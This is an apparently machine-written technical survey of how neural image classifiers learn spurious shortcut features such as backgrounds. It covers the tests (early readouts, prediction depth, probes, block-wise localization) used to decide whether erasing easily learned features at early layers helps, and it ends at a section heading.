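# Suppressing easily learned features in early layers to reduce a neural network's reliance on spurious correlations

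## Why networks learn the easy feature and neglect the hard one

Training adjusts a neural network classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels on the training examples, and the network can use any property of the input that helps it match them. Most photographs of pelicans show water behind the bird, so a network can label most pelicans correctly by detecting water, but it will then misclassify a pelican in a forest. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature, or a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A core feature, such as the shape of the bill, predicts the label both in training and under the conditions where people will use the model.

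One family of remedies attaches a small extra classifier to an early layer during training, finds the features there that already predict the label, and erases them so that the deeper layers must learn others. The best known of these methods is the feature sieve (SIFER), which Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) proposed in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*. The methods all rely on the claim that networks learn easy features first and that these features, once learned, slow or stop the learning of harder ones. Experiments and theory both support this claim, though the clearest evidence comes from artificial data.

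### Groups, conflicting examples and worst-group accuracy

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of waterbirds sit on water and 95% of landbirds sit on land. Combining each label with each background gives four groups, whose sizes Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) list in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. (Their table swaps the names of the two bird classes and also those of the two backgrounds; the version here follows the original construction.)

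| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are conflicting examples, meaning that their background suggests the wrong label. They make up 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier that used only the background would get every one of them wrong and still score 95% on the training set. Because average accuracy barely reflects this failure, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the four groups.

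Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set, where the loss measures how far the output is from the label. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group, in a task where guessing gives 50%. The same network was perfect on the training images in every group, so it had also fitted the 56 waterbirds on land, but in a way that did not generalise to new waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the network using the shortcut for the majority and memorising the exceptions one by one.

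But the 60% figure depends heavily on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with standard training on the same dataset by choosing the settings and stopping point based on worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. A gain over standard training therefore means little unless the reader knows how the baseline was tuned.

### When both features are perfect, the easy one still wins

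Waterbirds alone cannot show why the network relies on the background. Water may be easier to detect than the bird, or 240 exceptions may be too few to matter. Separating the effect of ease from that of predictive power requires data in which an easy feature and a hard feature predict the label equally well.

For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset to study simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on easily computed features and neglect harder ones. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a zero with an automobile and the other always pairs a one with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to determine the label.

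They trained networks on 50,000 of these images, then scrambled one half of the test images at a time so that the scrambled half no longer had any relation to the label. Scrambling the digits made the networks' outputs useless for predicting the label, while scrambling the photographs had essentially no effect, even on the distribution of the raw output scores. Four architectures behaved this way. The photographs were not too hard to learn, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell automobiles from trucks using the photographs alone.

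Because 95.4% is short of 100%, the digit may still have been the slightly better cue in practice. Shah and colleagues addressed this possibility with synthetic data in which the simpler feature was less predictive. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. A "linear" coordinate needs one piece, because positive examples lie on one side and negative examples on the other. A "7-slab" coordinate, along which the two classes alternate in seven bands, needs six. They gave networks one noisy linear coordinate that allowed at most 95% accuracy, alongside many 7-slab coordinates that each allowed 100%. The networks used only the linear coordinate and reached about 95% on test data. With that coordinate removed, the same networks learned the slabs and scored 100%.

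So the bias can reduce accuracy even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Neither averaging several independently trained networks nor adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) removed it, and the resulting models still ignored every complex feature.

Extending this to real photographs relies on a conjecture by Shah and colleagues that spurious features in practice tend to be simple. But simple features aren't always spurious. Tiwari and Shenoy themselves point out that in some datasets a simple feature may be the best predictor available, in which case erasing it does harm.

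### Gradient starvation

Why would a network stop at the digit when the photograph is there to be learned as well? Much of the answer lies in the loss function. Take two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let $f(x)$ be the network's output. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with confidence. The logistic loss, and its slope, are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\sigma(-m), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

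Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to this slope, so every update from an example, whichever feature it concerns, is multiplied by $\sigma(-m)$. At the start of training the margin is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. At a margin of 2 it is 0.12. Once the easy feature alone has produced a margin of 4, it is 0.018, a 28-fold drop. A photograph of a pelican at sea then barely changes the parameters that could detect the bill, even though the bill is as informative as before.

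The term for this is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined it for the case where frequent features starve rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features in the training data, and let $z_2^*$ be how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

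$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making the strong feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the weak one. They prove that this happens whenever the two features are coupled in a certain way and feature 1 is the stronger. The proof treats the network as very wide, so that its output is approximately linear in its parameters, and covers two classes and two features.

They also show the effect in a small example with points on a plane. In one arrangement no straight line separates the two classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. A slight shift of the points opens a narrow gap, and the network now draws a nearly straight boundary through it and ignores the vertical axis. Longer training did not bring the curve back, and nor did weight decay, dropout or a different optimiser. (They add that starvation is sometimes welcome. If the dominant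 feature also holds in the test data, neglecting the weaker ones prevents overfitting.)

Conflicting examples can supply most of the remaining training signal once a network has learned the easy feature. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds uses only the background and gives every matching image a margin of 4. Each conflicting image then has a margin of −4, and a factor of 0.982 instead of 0.018. The 4,555 matching images contribute about 82 units of signal in total, while the 240 conflicting ones, about one image in twenty, contribute about 236, or roughly three quarters of the total. That signal pushes the network to classify the conflicting images correctly, which it can do by learning what a waterbird looks like or by memorising the 240 images. A dataset without conflicting examples doesn't provide this signal.

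### Delayed or lost: two theories from 2026

Starvation could mean that the network learns the core feature late or never learns it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, determine which happens in a two-layer network, without assuming that the network is nearly linear. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR), and neither value alone gives any information about the label. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

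Early in training, both features grow exponentially at similar rates. But the constant push that the shortcut gets at each step is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the XOR feature's, so the shortcut soon becomes much stronger. As margins on the majority rise, the starvation factor then shrinks the XOR feature's growth exponentially. The theorem shows that, with enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, the network instead follows the shortcut almost completely. As $d$ grows, its accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the conflicting minority.

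The proof needs the minority share to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron. In the simulations, with $d=100$ and enough conflicting examples, some neurons do pick up the XOR rule later in training. The shortcut does not go away when that happens; the network splits into one set of neurons for each feature. In the idealised calculation the shortcut settles at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where the pulls of majority and minority cancel, and the core feature then grows at the rate

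$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This rate is 0.28 when 5% of the examples conflict with the shortcut, as in Waterbirds, and 0.09 when 1% do, so the core feature takes roughly three times as long to catch up. This suggests that the shortcut delays learning of the core feature, and that the delay is longer when the data contain fewer conflicting examples.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ask a related question in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*: when does more data move a learner off the shortcut? They treat learning as compression. To transmit the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible, one sends a predictive model and then the corrections that the model leaves necessary. For a model $p$ and $N$ examples, the cost to minimise is

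$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per label, compared with the best possible predictor. (Formally $D$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence.) They estimate $L$ from how much excess loss a network runs up before it has learned a feature, so a simple feature is one that takes few examples to learn.

A background model is cheap to describe and makes some errors. A bird model costs more and makes fewer. Setting the two totals equal gives the size of dataset at which the preference switches:

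$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

If the core model took 6,000 more bits to describe but saved 0.2 bits per example, the switch would come at 30,000 examples. Adding conflicting examples raises the saving per example, so the switch takes fewer examples. If the shortcut is perfect on the training data, the core model saves nothing, and more of the same data will never cause a switch.

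More training data can also make a network rely more on a spurious feature. Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits that also carried a watermark chosen from a large bank of patterns. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digits did, but took many examples to memorise. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. A method that erases easily learned features would wrongly target the digit here, since it is the core feature and easier to learn than the watermark.

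Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, a strong result for a benchmark whose features separate cleanly. The theory considers models that each use a single kind of feature, but real networks blend several and shift between them gradually.

### Layers, probes and usable information

Each layer of a deep network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, called activations, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Early layers are those near the input, and the last layer is usually a linear classifier. The feature sieve is based on the assumption that simple features are already available in early layers and spread from there through the rest of the network.

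Researchers use a linear probe to find out which features a layer holds. They freeze the network, feed it images, and train a linear classifier to predict a feature from one layer's activations. The classifier's accuracy is the feature's decodability at that layer. To measure the decodability of a coloured digit's shape, Tiwari and Shenoy label each image by shape regardless of colour, train the probe on validation data, and report its accuracy on test data. Shape and colour should be uncorrelated in the probing data, because otherwise the probe can predict shape from colour. A probe measures only whether a feature is available, so high decodability does not mean that the network uses it. The scrambling test of Shah and colleagues measures whether it does.

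"Availability" needs a careful definition. Classical information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another by their mutual information, which no processing can increase. By that measure, no layer can contain more information about the bird than the raw pixels do. But mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation could decipher it, but is useless to a reader without the key.

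Their remedy is to fix the set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, for example all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$ is then the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the set achieves, and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that $X$ brings:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

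Here $\varnothing$ means no input. With two equally common labels, the uncertainty about the label without any input is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier on a layer has an average loss of 0.3 bits, that layer holds 0.7 bits of linearly usable information about the label.

The XOR rule illustrates the difference. Its two input values together determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear classifier can get three of the four input combinations right, but none achieves a lower average log loss than always giving both labels even odds, so the linearly usable information is zero. Once a hidden layer has computed whether the two values differ, the full bit becomes usable. Xu and colleagues stress that computation can create usable information, and successive layers do this. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same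 measure to networks' internal representations. A layer that encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form may hold much information in total but little that a downstream model can use. An auxiliary classifier on an early layer also has limited capacity, so it can detect only the information that is usable to it at that depth.

### The datasets

Two of the datasets that researchers use to test early suppression are artificial and contain no conflicting training examples. In Tiwari and Shenoy's version of Colored MNIST, every 0 is red and every 1 is green, so colour and shape each predict the label. (Other papers colour more digits and add noise.) CIFAR-MNIST, described above, pairs digits with automobiles and trucks.

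Waterbirds images show real birds on pasted backgrounds. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which in this dataset correlates with being a woman. Tiwari and Shenoy state that women make up more than 99% of the blond training images, but Idrissi and colleagues report 22,880 of 24,267, or 94%. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or under 1%.

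BAR (Biased Activity Recognition) is a dataset for classifying images into six human actions. Every training image pairs the action with a typical background, such as climbing with rocks, while the test images use a different one, such as ice. NICO tests whether a classifier works in unfamiliar surroundings. Its animal subset has ten classes and ten contexts, but the training set includes only seven contexts for each class.

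ImageNet-9 groups part of the ImageNet photo collection into nine broad classes, whose labels correlate with surface texture. Tiwari and Shenoy test models trained on ImageNet-9 on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that researchers picked because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong.

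## Finding out whether early layers carry the shortcut

Erasing label-predictive features from an early layer can help only if the shortcut is among them. If the layer also holds the core feature, erasure removes that too. Several tests can largely determine beforehand which of these features the layer holds, most of them after only one or two epochs (passes through the training data) of standard training. The simplest test needs only the training labels, while the most detailed needs a second copy of the dataset in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

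### Confident mistakes at early layers

If an early layer holds information about the background of a Waterbirds image but little about the bird, an auxiliary classifier on that layer has to predict the type of bird from the background. Its predictions, called early readouts, should then be wrong on images where the background doesn't match the type of bird.

Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, tested whether early layers carry the shortcut in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained it on Waterbirds for one epoch and then fitted a linear classifier to each layer. The classifiers on early layers misclassified nearly 100% of the conflicting examples, while the one on the final layer misclassified far fewer. They found the same pattern on CelebA.

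The readouts misclassified nearly all the conflicting examples, but a poor classifier could do the same simply by getting many images wrong. Only about 10–20% of the readouts' errors were conflicting examples, whereas a classifier that used the background perfectly would get only conflicting examples wrong. If that rate applies to the Waterbirds training set, which has 240 conflicting images, the readouts got between 1,200 and 2,400 images wrong, or 25–50% of the set. Picking that many images at random would catch only a quarter to a half of the conflicting examples. So the early layers do carry the background, but the readouts' errors include too many other images to serve as a good list of conflicting examples.

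Confidence helps to separate the two kinds of error. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the highest and second-highest class probabilities in a readout $\mathbf p$. The confidence margin is

$$\mathrm{cm}(\mathbf p) = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}.$$

A readout of 95% waterbird and 5% landbird has a margin of 0.9, and one of 55% and 45% has a margin of 0.1. Tiwari and colleagues found a higher average margin on misclassified conflicting examples than on other errors, and the difference was larger at early layers than at late ones. One would expect this if the layer carries the background, because open water behind a landbird is then strong evidence for the wrong class.

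Tiwari and Shenoy (2024), in *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, call these confident errors a fairly strong automated sign that a model depends on "potentially spurious features". Their feature sieve uses the same readouts and erases the features that make them possible, using a forgetting loss that pushes the readout towards a uniform prediction.

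The test doesn't need group labels. One can sort the misclassified training images by margin and look at the top few hundred. If most of the landbirds there stand in front of water, the layer carries the background. But mislabelled images will also appear near the top, since a correct readout counts as a confident error when the label is wrong, so someone has to check the labels before concluding that there is a shortcut.

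### Reweighting with the same signal

Tiwari and colleagues used these errors to improve distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their method, DEDIER, leaves the early features alone and changes how much each training example counts. An example with label $y$ and early readout $\mathbf p$, whose most probable class is $\hat y$, gets the weight

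$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y = y,\\ e^{\beta\,\mathrm{cm}(\mathbf p)^{\alpha}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ sets the largest possible weight and $\alpha$ sets how the weight rises with confidence. The student then minimises

$$\sum_i \big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{label}}(x_i) + \lambda\, w_i\, \ell_{\text{teacher}}(x_i)\big].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{label}}$ is the usual loss on the true label and $\ell_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. Tiwari and colleagues set $\lambda=1$, so the student learns only from the teacher. After each epoch they retrain the auxiliary classifier and recompute all the weights, which keeps the weights up to date as the student changes. Earlier methods instead identified the difficult examples once, from the errors of a separate network.

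For Waterbirds, the tuned values were $\beta=4$ and $\alpha=0.05$. With these values, an error with a margin of 0.9 gets a weight of about 53 and an error with a margin of 0.1 gets 35, so the weight hardly depends on confidence. With $\alpha=0.5$, the two weights would be about 44 and 3.5, yet worst-group accuracy was almost the same (89.5%, compared with 90.3%). Most of the benefit on this dataset therefore seems to come simply from giving errors more weight.

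The examples that conflict with the shortcut do get larger weights on average. The average weight was 49 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 39 for the 184 landbirds on water, compared with 3 for landbirds on land and 11 for waterbirds on water. (The paper's table of weights swaps the names of these groups, so the groups are identified here by their sizes.) This weighting raises the conflicting examples' share of the total weight from 5% to about 31%.

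The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for the student and the teacher. DeTT, the closest competitor, copies the teacher's last layer into the student and adds a fixed weight to examples that an earlier network got wrong. The two text datasets are CivilComments and MultiNLI. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is any mention of a demographic group. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut is negation.

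| | Plain distillation | DeTT | DEDIER | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.9 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 84.4 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| CivilComments | 74.0 | 75.0 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| MultiNLI | 51.0 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 77.7 |

The advantage over DeTT on CelebA is far smaller than the variation between runs, and on MultiNLI DeTT achieves most of the improvement over plain distillation. Average accuracy was also higher than DeTT's on three datasets, but it fell from 86.7% to 84.4% on CivilComments.

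These results are limited evidence that early readouts can find unknown shortcuts. The student's training data had no group labels, but the teacher had been trained with them using Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group. Tiwari and colleagues also used group labels to tune DEDIER on worst-group validation accuracy. The early readouts therefore helped pass on to the student a correction that the teacher had already learned.

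On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell as the readout moved deeper, and tuning chose the earliest of three positions on every dataset except MultiNLI. This fits the claim that the shortcut is easiest to read from early layers. But the early readouts kept misclassifying conflicting examples until the end of training, while the error rates at the final layer became similar across the groups. The shortcut was still readable in the early layers even though the network's output no longer depended on it much. Before erasure, a positive early-readout test therefore needs a second check of whether the network's final predictions also fail on conflicting examples.

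### How many layers a prediction needs

An early readout shows that some label-predictive feature is available, but not whether it is easier to learn than the core feature. Baldock and colleagues (2021) introduced prediction depth, which addresses this by counting how many layers a network needs to classify an example. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) uses it to look for shortcuts.

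To compute it, they record the activations of a sample of training images at every layer. For a new image $x$ and layer $\ell$, they find the 29 recorded images with the most similar activations and take a vote among their labels, which gives a prediction $f_\ell(x)$. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the vote no longer changes:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\ell : f_j(x) = f_\ell(x)\ \text{for all } j > \ell\}.$$

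If the votes for a picture of a cow go "bird, cow, bird, cow" and stay at "cow" from then on, its depth is 4. The final prediction doesn't have to be correct. In two-class tasks, the depth is undefined when the vote is close to even in any of the last three layers, which happens often early in training. Using from 5 to 30 neighbours gave similar results.

Murali and colleagues argue that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. They formally define a spurious feature as harmful if breaking its correlation with the label makes the label harder for the model to predict. The same feature can therefore harm one model but not another. In their example, the position of a white patch reveals the class. A fully connected network can use the position, but a network that processes patches separately and ignores their order cannot.

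Their main experiment resembles Shah and colleagues' experiment with stacked images. They placed a spurious image above a core image, each of which perfectly predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-18 on two classes. At test time they blanked out the spurious half. The numbers in brackets are mean prediction depths, and accuracies are averages over four runs.

| Core half | Spurious half | Accuracy on the core half alone |
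|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Characters with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

The network ignored the spurious half and lost almost no accuracy when that half was harder, but accuracy fell to chance when it was easier, except in the last row. In that row the depths differ by only about one layer, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Murali and colleagues suggest that with such a small gap, the random initial weights determine which feature the network learns.

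But the claim that only easier features do harm holds here when both features predict the label equally well. Marty and colleagues' watermarks were harder to learn than the digits, yet networks with enough training data relied on the watermarks because they predicted the label better. Depth therefore identifies the shortcuts that early erasure could target, but a small or negative gap doesn't prove that a dataset is safe.

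Researchers plot the number of training images at each depth and look for a peak in the first few layers. Murali and colleagues found such peaks in chest X-ray classifiers built on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network. In one dataset, the COVID-19 and healthy images came from different sources, and in a pneumonia dataset, most of the diseased images came from one collection and most of the healthy ones from another. In both networks, most predictions were settled within the first four layers, although the tasks are hard for people. Heat maps showed that the regions influencing those layers were outside the lungs.

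Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is a subtler case. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. On a dataset from a single source, the network showed smaller peaks at layers 4 and 40, which were already present after one epoch. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, was 0.94 when the patients had a drain and 0.74 when they had none. Mean depth was 53 for data in which every patient had a drain and 75 for data in which none did.

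These depth differences also correspond to differences in the usable information described earlier. For the same two sets of X-rays, the uncertainty about the label after the network processed the image was 0.12 with drains and 0.23 without. Murali and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions about how information grows from layer to layer, a large enough gap in depth means that the data with the spurious feature has more usable information.

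An early peak doesn't always mean a shortcut, because some tasks are easy. Ordinary MNIST digits, for example, have a mean depth of 2.2. Training on a balanced dataset provides a control, because a peak that stays in place there isn't caused by the spurious correlation. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs in which 90% of cows stood on grass and 90% of birds were on water had a peak at its first layer and scored 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds reversed. When the training set had equal numbers of each combination, the depths shifted towards later layers and accuracy on reversed backgrounds rose to 80.2%.

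### Predicting the winner from an untrained network

If someone already suspects a particular shortcut and can label images for it, linear probes give a more direct comparison. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) show that this comparison is informative even before training. They probed randomly initialised AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks using generated images that varied in shape, texture and colour, with ten options for each. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

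They then trained the networks on data in which two of the features predicted the label perfectly. When colour was paired with shape, colour always ended up much more decodable, and when shape was paired with texture, shape did. This is the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

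The untrained ranking can therefore be used to predict, with very little compute, which feature a network will rely on. It does not show how early the feature appears, because Hermann and Lampinen probed only the upper layers: the last convolutional stage and two later layers in AlexNet, and the activations just before and after the final pooling step in ResNet-50. In AlexNet, features unrelated to the label were most decodable at the last convolutional stage and became less decodable in the layers above it. Finding out whether the shortcut is already decodable at the much earlier layer one plans to erase requires a separate measurement.

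A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better, provided the easy feature predicts it well enough. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 binary values in which a hard feature (an XOR rule) predicted the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often an easy linear feature did. The network relied mostly on the hard feature when the easy one was a weak predictor, but relied on the easy one instead once it was right 80% of the time.

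In the same experiment, the hard feature was reliably decodable only in networks that used it, and even nonlinear decoders recovered little more. The individual input values were still partly decodable in the other networks, but those networks hadn't computed the combination that mattered. If the core feature is missing in this way, refitting the last layer can't recover it. The network has to learn the feature during training, which early erasure is meant to force.

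*ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) warns that decodability tests such as probing flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with one another, and that scores are not comparable across layers or types of concept. The uncorrelated probing data described earlier addresses the first problem. For the second, comparing the two features within one layer is safer than following one feature's score through the network. The probe should also have about the same capacity as the auxiliary classifier that will guide the erasure, because a linear probe can miss a core feature that a larger auxiliary classifier would find and erase.

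### Which layers cause the damage

A layer may contain the shortcut without causing the network's errors. To measure how much a layer contributes to those errors, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) trains some parts of a network on data with the shortcut and other parts on data without it.

They start with a clean dataset, in which the cue doesn't predict the label, and make a skewed copy, in which it nearly always does. For CIFAR-10 photographs the cue is a handwritten digit blended into the upper-left corner, which serves as a watermark. (The watermark figures below are for the more visible of the two versions they tried.) For Waterbirds it is the background, and for CelebA it is gender. They then divide the network into six blocks, the first being the initial convolutional layer and the last being the final linear classifier, and train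 two copies side by side. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images and the skewed version of the same batch.
2. Update the clean network on the clean batch.
3. Update the twin network on the skewed batch.
4. Overwrite a chosen set of the twin's blocks with those of the clean network.

The chosen blocks learn only from clean data, while the others learn from skewed data and adapt to the chosen blocks as training proceeds. Swapping the datasets trains the chosen blocks on skewed data and the others on clean data. All blocks receive the same number of updates with the same settings, so any difference in accuracy comes from the data.

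Let $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{skew}}$ be the error rates of the fully clean and fully skewed networks, both on clean test data. For a set of blocks $B$, the two measures are

$$\text{encoding}(B) = \frac{e_{\text{skew}} - e(B\text{ clean, rest skewed})}{e_{\text{skew}} - e_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{forgetting}(B) = \frac{e(B\text{ skewed, rest clean}) - e_{\text{clean}}}{e_{\text{skew}} - e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

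Encoding is the share of the damage that disappears if $B$ never learns from the shortcut. Forgetting is the share that remains if only $B$ learns from the shortcut, and it reflects how much of the core feature those blocks have lost.

No single block accounted for all of the encoding or all of the forgetting in any of four architectures. The effects of individual blocks also aren't additive. For the watermark in DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, the single-block encoding shares sum to about 150%, while the forgetting shares sum to 3%. On CelebA, training any one block on clean data usually made little difference, but doing so for the fifth block of VGG-11, a plain convolutional network, raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%.

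Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore also grouped the blocks by adding one at a time, starting from the input, and recorded how much each contributed. The table gives these contributions for a ResNet-18 that started from public ImageNet weights, with a cue that almost always matched the label.

| | Blocks 1–3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, watermark | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
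| Encoding, Waterbirds background | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Encoding, CelebA gender | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Forgetting, watermark | 3% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 2% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

The networks encode the watermark earlier than gender. In all four architectures, about 60% of the gender encoding on CelebA is in the fifth block, which is the last convolutional stage in ResNet-18. DeiT-Ti, a transformer, encodes the watermark even earlier, with about 81% of the encoding in its first three blocks.

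On Waterbirds, the skewed ResNet-18 had an error rate of 18.2%, compared with 2.1% for the clean one. Training the first three blocks on clean data would close 37% of that gap, lowering the error to about 12%. On CelebA, the same step would lower the error only from 19.4% to about 18.5%.

Forgetting, by contrast, arises mostly at the final linear layer, which accounts for between 67% and 88% of it across the three datasets and four architectures. If the earlier blocks learn from skewed data but the last layer learns from clean data, at most a third of the forgetting remains. Much of the core feature is therefore still available just before the final layer, which favours last-layer retraining.

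Where the encoding happens depends mainly on the dataset and the architecture. Together, these two factors explain 87.0% of the variation according to the paper's introduction and 83.8% according to its results section. The paper also gives two figures, 62.3% and 57.0%, for how much of the variation in forgetting is explained by the frequency of the cue and the choice of optimiser. With either set of figures, a result from one dataset and network can't safely be applied to another. An earlier workshop paper, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025), found variation even among patch-like cues, with those on every image of a class affecting deeper layers more than those on only some.

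Pretraining also affects where the network encodes the shortcut. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained ResNet-18 from random weights, the first three blocks accounted for 46% of the background encoding, compared with 37% in the pretrained network. The CelebA encoding remained mostly in the later layers, with 59% in the fifth block.

Together with a few controls, their measures explained 54% of the variation in how much lowering a block's learning rate reduced the damage, 32% for freezing all blocks but one, and almost none for weight decay. Tsoy and Konstantinov didn't test erasure. Training a block on clean data creates no pressure to strengthen the shortcut but also none to remove it, so it may still be available to later blocks. Erasure actively removes the shortcut, so it could achieve more at an early layer than the encoding shares suggest.

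### When to erase early

Few people outside a laboratory study can repeat the block-by-block experiment, because it requires a clean copy of the training data, and anyone who has one can simply train on it. The published results are more useful as a guide to what to expect from each kind of cue. The other tests are practical to run on the actual dataset.

| Test | Favours early erasure | Speaks against it |
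|---|---|---|
| Final predictions | Much worse on conflicting examples | Similar on matching and conflicting examples |
| Early readout after one epoch | Confidently wrong on most conflicting examples | About as accurate on conflicting examples as on others |
| Probes at the layer to be erased | Shortcut decodable, core feature near chance | Core feature as decodable as the shortcut, or more so |
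| Prediction depth | Early peak in a difficult task, which moves deeper on balanced data | Early peak in an easy task, or a gap of about one layer |
| Kind of cue | Watermark, patch or simple background | Gender or another cue that takes many layers to compute |
| Probe just below the output | Core feature missing | Core feature decodable, so last-layer retraining may be enough |

When the tests disagree, the probes at the layer to be erased should count most. The forgetting loss acts on anything that predicts the label, so if the bird's shape is as readable at that layer as the water, erasure will damage both. Moving to an earlier layer may help if the shortcut is still readable there and the core feature is not. Early erasure is unsuitable if no layer separates the two. Probes can't be used when nobody can name the suspected shortcut, so the choice then has to rest on the final predictions,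 the confident early errors and the depth plot.

None of these four studies erased any features, so the rule is inferred from where shortcuts arise and how easy they are. Results on CelebA are a reason not to apply it too strictly. Tsoy and Konstantinov's measurements indicate that gender is a late cue, but Tiwari and Shenoy report that the feature sieve improved hair-colour classification on that dataset. Early erasure may remove simple features that later layers would have used to compute gender, though neither study tested this. If the shortcut is a late cue, the search should therefore include deeper layers, and the expected benefit is smaller. A layer where a core feature is already readable should not be used for erasure at all.

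## The identify-and-erase training procedure, step by step

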